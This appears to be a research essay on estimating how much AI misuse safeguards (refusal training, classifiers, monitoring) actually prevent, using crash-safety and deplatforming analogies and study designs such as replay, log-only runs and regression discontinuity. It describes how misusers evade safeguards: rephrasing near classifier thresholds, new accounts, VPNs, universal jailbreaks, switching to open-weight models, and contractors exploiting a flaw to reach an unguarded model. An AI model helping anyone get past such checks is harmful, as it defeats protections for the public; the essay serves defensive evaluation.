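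The first American data were worse. NHTSA compared fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 in cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes and the first two with them. For every 100 collisions between vehicles on dry roads, the cars without antilock brakes had 42 fatal crashes in which they ran off the road or rolled over, and the cars with them had 54, or 28% more. Many drivers did not yet know how to use the system, and from 1995 safety campaigns told them to keep their foot on the brake. Kahane and Dang then analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007, and the table gives the changes they found for cars with antilock brakes.

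| | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | Any severity, all roads | Any severity, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Ran off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
| Hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |

The effect on fatal crashes is near zero (90% interval from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction) because the safeguard reduces some types of fatal crash and increases others. The statistically significant 6% reduction in all crashes is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers always return to their old level of risk.

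Compensation could explain part of the increase in road departures. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany have found that drivers with antilock brakes go faster, follow more closely and brake later. But a roadside study by NHTSA found no significant difference in speed between cars with and without antilock brakes, although the cars with them were slightly faster on average at every site. Faster driving should also cause more collisions with other vehicles, yet at-fault collisions fell the most. Alternatively, panicking drivers may be swerving off the road because antilock brakes let them keep steering. Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the increase.

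Antilock brakes also changed how often cars were hit from behind, the usual control event. Evans compared seven General Motors models from the last year without antilock brakes and the first year with them, using side impacts as the measure of exposure. On wet roads, antilock cars were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. An analyst who used hits from behind as the control would get an odds ratio of 0.68 ÷ 1.30, or 0.52, and report 48% effectiveness instead of 32%. NHTSA's control crashes included cars hit while standing still, which avoids most of this problem.

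### Why attackers are a harder case

Drivers who rely too much on their brakes still don't want to crash, which limits how far they adapt, and most adapt without noticing. Someone who wants help with an attack wants the outcome that the safeguard is meant to prevent. They can try again on the same system, open another account, or switch to another provider. They can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot block or record anything.

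Learning can make a safeguard more or less effective over time. The increase in fatal road departures with antilock brakes shrank from 28% to 9% as drivers got used to them, and the teaching campaigns probably helped. Attackers, however, learn how to get past a safeguard, and Anthropic reports that persistent ones test its defences continuously. An estimate made just after launch may therefore be too high a few months later, unless the developer keeps improving the safeguard. If a classifier stops 80% of misusers in its first month and loses a tenth of its effectiveness every month after that, it will stop 47% in the sixth month. The six-month average, 62%, would be too low for the first month and too high for the sixth.

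### The net effect after displacement

The simplest estimate of what a safeguard prevents overall, after displacement, needs three numbers:

net effect = b × (1 − m × s)

Here b is the share of misusers the safeguard blocks, m is the share of blocked people who go elsewhere, and s is their chance of success there relative to the chance they would have had on the original system without the safeguard. Suppose that 100 people would have got help, and that a safeguard blocks 90% of them. Of the 90 blocked people, 70% (63 people) try another system, where they are 80% as successful, so about 50 get help. Together with the 10 who were never blocked, 60 people succeed. The safeguard has prevented about 40% of completed misuse:

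0.9 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.396

| Share blocked | Share of blocked who go elsewhere | Relative success there | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 99% | 70% | 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| 90% | 20% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, eliminating nine tenths of the remaining failures adds only four points. Halving the success of people who go elsewhere adds 25 points, but their success depends mostly on other companies' safeguards. Their relative success can exceed 100% if people who would have settled for a guarded model find a more helpful one. If 70% moved and did one and a half times as well there, the safeguard would slightly increase completed misuse.

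The share blocked must be the share of users still blocked after all retries, not the higher share of attempts blocked. The formula also assumes that the people who move are typical of everyone blocked. If the most determined and capable people are the most likely to move, the formula will overstate the net reduction in harm.

Displacement also contaminates comparison groups, as could have happened with the Grok app after X's restrictions. Suppose two similar platforms each have 1,000 completed misuses a month, and one adds a classifier that stops 500 of them. If 200 of those then succeed on the other platform, its count rises to 1,200. Difference-in-differences would estimate the classifier's effectiveness at (500 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 70% using changes in counts, or 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.2 = 58% using percentage changes. The classifier actually prevented 500 misuses on its own platform and 300 across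 both, which are 50% and 30% of its platform's original total. If all 500 had succeeded on the other platform, the classifier would have prevented nothing overall, but the two estimates would have risen to 100% and 67%.

The same thing can happen within one company during a gradual launch, if a blocked person opens a second account that the classifier does not yet cover. Adding up misuse across covered and uncovered accounts would reveal this displacement, but not displacement to another system.

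### Displacement after bans on social media

Researchers have tracked where some users went after social media companies banned them or their communities. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reviews two studies of Reddit's bans on hateful communities. About 20% of the affected profiles became inactive on average after the 2015 bans, and about 15% of the affected users left Reddit permanently after a larger round in 2020. If 15% of blocked AI misusers moved elsewhere and all of them succeeded there, a safeguard that blocked 90% of misusers would still have a net effect of about 77%.

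Those percentages are not estimates of m, because some people who left Reddit may have given up on such communities, and others may have joined a new site while staying on Reddit. Still, many did move to other sites. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), the users who arrived after the June 2015 ban crashed the servers of Voat, a near copy of Reddit with little moderation. Later bans of conspiracy and pro-Trump communities also sent measurable waves of users there.

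How completely a group moves elsewhere after a ban depends on what holds it together. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed members of banned Reddit communities for six months before and after the bans. Those who moved to Voat mostly joined a new community with the same purpose. After Reddit banned a community devoted to mocking fat people, only 6% of the former members who stayed on Reddit took part in a similar one. Believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory were much harder to disperse.

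People who move may also become more active. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) matched 15 million posts on Gettr, a lightly moderated rival of Twitter, with 12 million tweets. It identified 454 verified Gettr users whose Twitter accounts had been suspended. They posted similar material to people who used both platforms, but were five times as active on Gettr and more likely to keep using it. Counting the people who move can therefore understate how much activity moves with them. The sample includes only banned users who joined Gettr, so it cannot show how many did not.

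Some displacement is brief. In August 2022, an internet provider cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that its users moved quickly to Telegram, a messaging service, where their activity sometimes exceeded the forum's own. When the forum came back online, most of them returned and the Telegram channels declined. Lolcow Farm, a rival forum, saw no lasting change. Data from only the first few weeks would have shown large displacement, while data from only the final state would have shown almost no effect from the ban.

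Bans can still reduce the total across platforms. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers received less attention online overall, and its review of earlier work notes that relocated communities usually attract fewer newcomers. Most of an influencer's audience does not follow them to a new platform, but a chatbot's answer is just as useful to someone who moves alone. AI misusers therefore probably move more readily than banned Reddit users, and lose less by moving.

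### Misuse that moves between AI systems

Direct evidence from AI companies consists of individual cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several AI models. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to plan automated phishing they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted a group that Anthropic had recently flagged.

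Most of this is people combining tools, which they might do even if no model ever refused them. A move to another tool counts as displacement only if it follows a block. One case from October 2025 comes close. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, ChatGPT refused to help with a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the user later had it polish a report on a campaign that had gone ahead. CyberScoop connects the account to a Chinese law enforcement agency and says that the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign. A count of refusals would include the first request as a success for the safeguard, even though the campaign still took place.

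Users can also get around restrictions by country. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably run from China, that used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Its members posed as Americans to campaign against data centres in the United States. If a developer launched a safeguard in some countries first, people like these could avoid it by appearing to be in a country without it.

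These cases show that misuse moves between systems, but they cannot be used to estimate m or s because companies usually cannot see what a banned user did next.

### Deterrence

A safeguard can also stop people who never run into it. Someone who expects a refusal, a ban or a report to the police may not try at all. If that person drops the plan altogether, the formula above understates the benefit. Let d be the share of would-be misusers who give up in advance:

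net effect = d + (1 − d) × b × (1 − m × s)

If d is 20%, the 40% from the worked example rises to 52%. Monitoring probably depends on deterrence more than classifiers do, since it usually acts after the model has answered.

One company's logs cannot distinguish deterrence from displacement to other tools, because the requests don't arrive in either case. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reports that hackers are avoiding ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in large numbers. If they have abandoned AI, the safeguards have achieved more than any count of blocked requests would show. But they may have moved to open-weight models, in which case the three companies' records will improve by the same amount while the hacking continues.

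Deterrence also distorts comparisons, but in the opposite direction from displacement. Suppose that a developer runs a classifier on half of its accounts, and that each half includes 1,000 misusers who would otherwise succeed. Misusers hear that the company is blocking people, and because they don't know which half they are in, 200 in each half give up. The classifier stops half of the remaining 800 in the guarded half. The developer compares 400 completed misuses with 800 and reports an effectiveness of 50%, but the launch cut misuse by 60% in the guarded half and by 20% in the other.

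## Outcomes too rare to count

All the comparisons so far divide one count by another, so they need events to count. Traffic deaths are rare per mile driven, and the misuse that worries AI developers most, such as help with a biological weapon, may never have happened on a given system.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles n requests and none of them leads to completed misuse. The true rate could still be above zero. If each request has a small chance p of leading to misuse, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no misuse at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance drops to 5% when np reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. Statisticians call the result the rule of three:

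95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no misuse appears in n requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the misuse rate is about 3/n, or 3 per 1,000 for a thousand requests. The 3 becomes 4.7 if misuse appears once, 6.3 if it appears twice, and 10.5 if it appears five times.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

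Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, had covered almost exactly that distance by June 2026, at 271.3 million miles. Waymo still doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would have had about 3.4 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 3% chance of no fatal crashes and a 15% chance of at most one, so a single fatal crash would make the comparison inconclusive.

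### How many events a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A short calculation works for two groups with equal exposure. The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the size of the count, so the difference between two square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. For 95% confidence and 80% power, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times that, or 1.98. If a measure lowers the expected count from N to N × (1 − e), then:

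N ≈ 1.98² ÷ (1 − √(1 − e))²

| True reduction (e) | Events needed in the group without the measure | Miles per group, at 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million | Requests per group, at one completed misuse per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 0.7 billion | 8 million |
| 50% | 46 | 3.7 billion | 46 million |
| 20% | 352 | 28 billion | 352 million |
| 10% | 1,488 | 119 billion | 1.5 billion |

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a feature in millions of cars can reach these totals. But each feature prevents only some kinds of crash, and even PARTS, with 98 million vehicles, got unstable estimates for fatal crashes. A large AI developer can probably reach the numbers in the last column easily, but those numbers are enough only if somebody finds every case and the cases are independent. The developer needs much larger numbers if a small group of users causes most of the cases,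 as on Grok.

Evaluators of driverless cars started with common outcomes and moved to rarer ones as the miles accumulated. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury than for human drivers, and a study at 56.7 million miles could split the crashes into eleven types. By June 2026 Waymo could report 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about 3 crashes instead of 58. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

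With so few events, small errors in the records matter. Waymo sets a crash aside as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. If two such crashes had been serious, the reduction would be 91% instead of 95%. The result also applies only to the places where the cars drive, which analysts cited by Quartz (2026) describe as urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities and lists the reduction in each as 100%. The rule of three gives very different results for these cities.

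| | Miles (millions) | Expected at the human rate | Published reduction | What zero crashes can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 100% | At least 70% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 100% | At least 16% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 100% | Could be up to 58% more |

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic accidentally ran something close to a test of what happens without a classifier. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the episode, and The Next Web gives the details. Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, most of them able to hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors handled the vetting, and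 many of these people faced no screening that could have stopped even a low-level threat actor.

Because the same setting had switched off the logging, Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. It had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

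Zero cases in 133 million exchanges gives an upper bound of about 2 per 100 million. But exchanges are not independent, because each contractor had about 2,700 on average and a person with bad intentions would probably send many harmful requests. The bound per person, 3 ÷ 50,000 or 6 per 100,000, is therefore more meaningful. At that bound, a public service with 100 million users would have 6,000 misusers.

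Both bounds assume that the scan missed nothing. If it catches only half of real cases, they double, to about 5 per 100 million exchanges and 12 per 100,000 people. Anthropic may be able to estimate the detection rate from the red-teaming transcripts. If it knows how many of them contained harmful biology requests, the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged is the detection rate for red-teamers, though a careful misuser would be harder to spot. If five of the ambiguous conversations, from five different people, were misuse, the per-person bound would rise from about 6 to 21 per 100,000.

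The larger weakness is that staff did not read most of the red-teaming transcripts. They read 30 of the 378 and found no misuse, but there could still be misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would look just like a colleague's, and the review excluded most such requests because they came from red-teamers.

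The absence of known cases cannot show what the classifier prevents. If the estimated rate without the classifier is zero, its effectiveness can't be calculated, and the data would fit an effectiveness of 0% or 99%. Comparing these contractors with contractors after April 2026 would not help much. Even if 6 in 100,000 were misusers, detecting a halving would take about 760,000 people in each group. Adding more guarded users would not make up for having only 50,000 unguarded ones. Waymo's own data illustrate this. Once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, adding more miles hardly narrows the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

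Contractors also differ from the public because their employer knows their names, they have tasks to do, and they expect other people to read their conversations. Few would have known that the classifiers were off. Biological misuse does occur elsewhere. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 devotes a section to it, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the activity as research that could have led to biological weapons. Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company as saying that no developer had previously published evidence of such misuse.

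A second lapse involved people more like real attackers, since they had already broken the rules. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, without the biological classifiers. There were too few contractors to support a useful upper bound on the rate of misuse.

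Assuming the scan worked well and the excluded transcripts were harmless, the eleven months of data rule out frequent misuse by this workforce. If one contractor in 1,000 had sought help with a weapon, there would have been about 50 cases. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are only partly reassuring, though. The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a single exchange could help a great deal if someone is stuck on one step.

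### Surrogate outcomes

When the outcome that matters is too rare to count, researchers often count a more common one that they expect to rise and fall with it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome. The surrogate for a fatal crash might be an injury or a near miss, and the surrogate for a completed biological attack might be a request that an AI model partly helped with.

A surrogate works if the safeguard leaves the ratio of serious outcomes to surrogate events unchanged. Otherwise:

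true effectiveness = 1 − (1 − effectiveness on the surrogate) × (serious outcomes per surrogate event with the safeguard ÷ the same without it)

Suppose that 1,000 people a month get partial help with a weapon and 10 of them go on to build one. A classifier halves the number who get partial help, but the 500 people it stops were only curious and would not have built a weapon. The share of people with partial help who build one rises from 1% to 2%, so the classifier cuts the surrogate outcome by 50% without preventing any weapons. This pattern is likely because the people most committed to an attack are also the most willing to work around a classifier.

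The best-known failure of a proxy outcome in medicine came to light in a trial from the late 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Antilock brakes are a milder example. They reduced crashes overall by 6% but hardly changed the number of fatal ones.

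Very minor events are particularly poor surrogates. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour, so a count of all collisions includes many trivial ones. Even injury crashes are a mix of types, and Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of them at intersections but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. An 82% reduction across all injury crashes would carry over to deaths only if fatal crashes had the same mix of types, or if the fleet prevented every type about equally well.

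Several surrogates are available for AI misuse, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Surrogate | Why a developer might use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmful requests (near misses) | Easy to count | The classifier creates them, and blocked people send more |
| Answers that give partial help | More common than complete help | The missing part may be the only hard part, or something the person already knows |
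| Accounts that keep trying after several refusals | Persistence suggests real intent | A better safeguard makes determined people try more often, while a ban ends the count without ending the attempt |

Partial help is probably the best of these measures, if reviewers grade the answers without knowing whether the classifier was on. The developer should count answers that give at least partial help, because a count of partial answers alone would fall if more people got complete ones. Waymo groups serious injuries with deaths for the same reason. Persistence is more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for measuring effectiveness.

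For safety features that have been on the road long enough to have death counts, crash researchers can check whether reductions in injuries, the surrogate, predicted reductions in deaths. AI developers have no comparable record, so nobody can yet say how much a 50% fall in partial help reduces the chance of an attack.

### Modelling how many people give up

The other option is to calculate the rare outcome from parts that are easier to measure. Waymo did this for deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own car in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

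*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an argument that an AI system's misuse risk stays below a set limit. The threat it considers is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm. The main question is how much longer the safeguards would make the project take, and whether the novice would give up first.

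Threat experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the system to fulfil them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unguarded model's). The result is a curve relating hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled. Constant bans would slow the testing, so the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the curve.

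The model combines this curve with several other inputs:

- a, the number of projects a year, and D, the average damage if one succeeds
- T, the time that people are willing to invest, which varies from person to person
- p(t), the chance of success after time t, with no assistant and with an unguarded one
- Q, the number of harmful requests a person makes per day with an unguarded assistant
- E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards

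Making r requests of an unguarded assistant takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The risk is a × D × the average of p(T) over everyone who starts a project. Subtracting the risk with no assistant gives the uplift, the extra harm due to the AI system. (The formula printed for the risk with no assistant uses the unguarded curve, evidently by mistake.)

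In this invented example, 100 people start a project each year. Of these, 50 give up after one month, 30 after three months and 20 after six. The percentages are their chances of success by the time they give up.

| | Stop at 1 month (50 people) | Stop at 3 months (30) | Stop at 6 months (20) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 10% | 30% | 10 |
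| Safeguards double the time every request takes | 0.5% | 4% | 10% | 3.45 |
| Safeguards cost two weeks once, then nothing | 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 8.05 |

The safeguards prevent about two thirds of successes in the third row but only a fifth in the fourth, where the person finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. After one month of testing, red-teamers would have fulfilled the same number of requests in both cases. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the developer extends the curve beyond the end of the test, which is why Clymer and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout deployment. The UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper, adds in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that new evasion methods will emerge and more people will try them.

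Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. The model treats the number of projects as fixed, so it leaves out people who are deterred from starting one and people who start because a capable assistant is available. It also treats projects as independent, although one published jailbreak would help all of them at once. The red-teamers are supposed to be more skilled than novices, so the result is closer to a lower bound on effectiveness than to a best estimate.

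Deployment data could test several of the inputs.

| Input | Source in the model | What deployment data could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion time, E(r) | Red team | Time from the first refusal to the first harmful answer in confirmed cases |
| Time people will invest, T | Experts | How long blocked people keep trying, including on new accounts |
| Requests per day, Q | Experts and capability tests | Pace of harmful requests in confirmed cases |
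| Set of harmful requests | Experts | Whether real misusers ask for the same things in the same order |
| Number of projects, a | Experts | A minimum from confirmed cases, and an upper bound from the rule of three |
| Chances of success, p(t) | Experts and capability tests | Almost nothing, since the work happens offline |
| Damage, D | Experts | Nothing |

Evasion time is probably the most valuable check, but the developer must include people who never succeeded. If ten people get through after an average of 5 hours and ninety give up after 20 hours without success, the 5-hour average greatly understates the barrier. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles this by recording the ninety as "more than 20 hours". It assumes that people who gave up would have succeeded at the same rate as those who continued, had they kept trying,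 which is doubtful if the least skilled quit first. The data on T have a different flaw, because someone who stops may have moved to another system.

The two inputs that are hardest to estimate, a and D, cancel when the developer calculates effectiveness as a percentage, much as exposure cancels in a ratio of crash counts. But the developer needs both to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the resulting estimate can be very uncertain. In Anthropic's assessment of novel biological weapons, as thezvi reports it, each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor, a 400-fold difference.

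The safety case also depends on the developer noticing problems quickly. In one simulation, risk crossed the limit three months after the release of a universal jailbreak, so Clymer and colleagues considered a promise to fix such problems within a month sufficient. Their evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own procedures and their judgement that outsiders probably can't remove them. But at Anthropic, an internal setting kept the classifiers off the contractor platforms for eleven months.

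## Study designs for refusal training, classifiers and monitoring

When a type of misuse is too rare to count directly, developers can still measure how their safeguards against it affect more common types. The right comparison depends on whether the safeguard applies to a whole model version, as refusal training does, to individual requests, as a classifier does, or to accounts, as monitoring does.

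### Replaying stored requests through two versions of a model

Misuse rates fluctuate even without a release, which complicates evaluating refusal training by comparing misuse before and after one. For the typical kind of bad behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked at OpenAI, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

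Replay avoids the problem because both versions answer the same stored requests, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. The unit of analysis is the request. Nobody outside the company receives the new answers, so the developer can include a version without refusal training. Suppose that version gives harmful answers to 400 of the stored requests, and the released model, made from the same base model, does so for 60. The training then prevents 85% of harmful answers per attempt. Comparing two successive releases would mix the effect of the training with the effects of every other change.

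The main threat is that people ask different things once the model changes. They rephrase after refusals and bring harder tasks to more capable models. Williams and colleagues also cite new applications, world events and seasons as reasons that requests change. The later messages in a stored conversation also respond to the old model's answers, which the new model might never have given. A developer can estimate how much the change in requests matters by replaying requests from before and after the model change. The figures here are invented and show harmful answers per million requests.

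| | Requests from before the release | Requests from after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 300 |
| New model | 50 | 120 |

The estimated effectiveness is 75% on the earlier requests and 60% on the later ones, while a plain before-and-after comparison, 200 against 120, gives 40%. The 60% is the best guide to how the new model handles current requests, because the later requests include the tricks people now use. But they also include retries by people whom the new model refused, so the old model's rate of 300 on these requests is not the rate it would have had if it had stayed in service.

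Williams and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5.4, running it on conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own. They concluded that changes in what users asked would have made their forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Their worst error came mostly from differences between the replay setup and the real product. Simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but few of the users in those conversations were determined attackers.

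Randomly sampling requests is an inefficient way to study rare misuse, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misuse is likely and using weights to correct for the oversampling. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Using WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would behave better.

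### Running a classifier without blocking

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. That is 95% effectiveness per attempt, but only on attacks that Anthropic generated. To estimate effectiveness on real requests, a developer can run a classifier in log-only mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking it.

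In a follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic ran a newer system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 system but also gives 0.073% for a previous-generation system, so different thresholds and traffic probably account for much of the drop. These rates measure how often a classifier interrupts people, most of whom mean no harm, and not how much misuse it stops.

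To estimate how much misuse a classifier would prevent beyond what the model already refuses, reviewers have to read the model's responses. Suppose a classifier in log-only mode flags 5,000 of ten million requests. Reviewers find that 3,700 were legitimate, 900 were misuse attempts that the model refused, and 400 were misuse attempts that got useful help. A sample of unflagged requests suggests that another 100 misuse attempts got help. Blocking the flagged requests would therefore have stopped about 400 of 500 completed misuses, or 80%. Counting all 1,300 flagged misuse attempts as prevented would wrongly credit the classifier with the 900 that refusal training had already stopped.

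The log should also record where the classifier would have cut off the answer. As *Exstill* explains, a system that checks answers in larger chunks either delays the reply or lets more of it reach the user before the check. If the first paragraph already contained the useful part, blocking the rest would not have kept that part from the user.

Log-only mode estimates the effect per attempt at launch, before anyone has run into the classifier and responded by rephrasing, leaving or opening a second account. The drawback is that the 400 people in the example get help. That is hard to justify for dangerous subjects unless an older classifier keeps blocking at the same time, in which case the test measures only what the new classifier adds.

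### Launching in stages

A staged rollout captures how people react to a classifier. The developer turns the classifier on for some accounts or regions before others, until everyone has it, and uses difference-in-differences to compare changes in completed misuse. If the order is random, the early and late groups differ only by chance.

Assigning the classifier by account gives a developer millions of units, but a blocked person can easily open another account that the classifier doesn't cover yet. Moving to another region takes more effort, but there may be only 20 regions, and a jailbreak that spreads through one of them can hide the classifier's effect. The best option is probably to group accounts that share a payment card or device and assign each group as a unit. These groups can be used to estimate the effect per user, while regions can be used to estimate the effect on the whole platform.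 Neither estimate includes misuse that moves to other companies.

### Requests just above and just below the threshold

If a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.80, a request scoring 0.81 gets blocked and one scoring 0.79 gets an answer, although the two are probably much alike. Small accidents of wording can put a request on either side of the threshold, so blocking is close to random for requests near it. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens after requests just above the threshold with what happens after those just below it.

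Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this design to Facebook. One of them worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold from the default view, and it deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them. The data covered 412 million public comments by 1.3 million American adults from June to August 2022. For each user and each discussion thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and tracked what that user did next or what happened next in that thread.

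The threshold did not settle every case, since Facebook also deleted some low-scoring comments after complaints and exempted some high-scoring ones. The design is then called fuzzy, and the estimate needs a correction:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted

If the share of comments deleted rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and later violations per user drop from 0.24 to 0.18, the effect of one deletion is −0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. The researchers estimated both jumps by fitting lines on each side of the threshold, weighting comments near it more heavily. They counted a comment as a violation if Facebook later hid or deleted it.

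| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| First-time offenders: all comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: later violations | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: all later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |

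Deletion halved first-time offenders' violations in the first week, but they also commented about a third less, so violations per comment fell by only about 24%. After 28 days, the drop in commenting was no longer statistically significant, but the drop in violations remained. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in short threads, but it had no detectable effect in longer ones. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect anywhere.

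The deletion estimates compare deleted comments with comments that Facebook mostly hid, so they may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. They also apply only to comments near the threshold. Facebook's own systems counted the violations, so a user who learned to word threats in a way the classifier missed would appear to have reformed.

An AI developer could use the same design with the account as the unit and harmful help obtained over the following month as the outcome. The comparison would show whether users got harmful help later despite the block, a per-user effect that log-only mode cannot estimate.

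A classifier that scores an answer while the model writes it stops scoring once it blocks the answer, so an answer that would have reached 0.99 may enter the log at 0.81. Some of the worst requests would then fall in the group just above the threshold but not in the group just below it. The developer can avoid this by using the score that the prompt receives before the model starts to answer.

Attackers who rephrase until a request passes will often end up just below the threshold, so the group there contains more attackers than it otherwise would. Using only the first borderline request from each account reduces this bias, unless people keep opening new accounts. An unexpectedly large number of requests just below the threshold is a warning sign of this kind of rephrasing.

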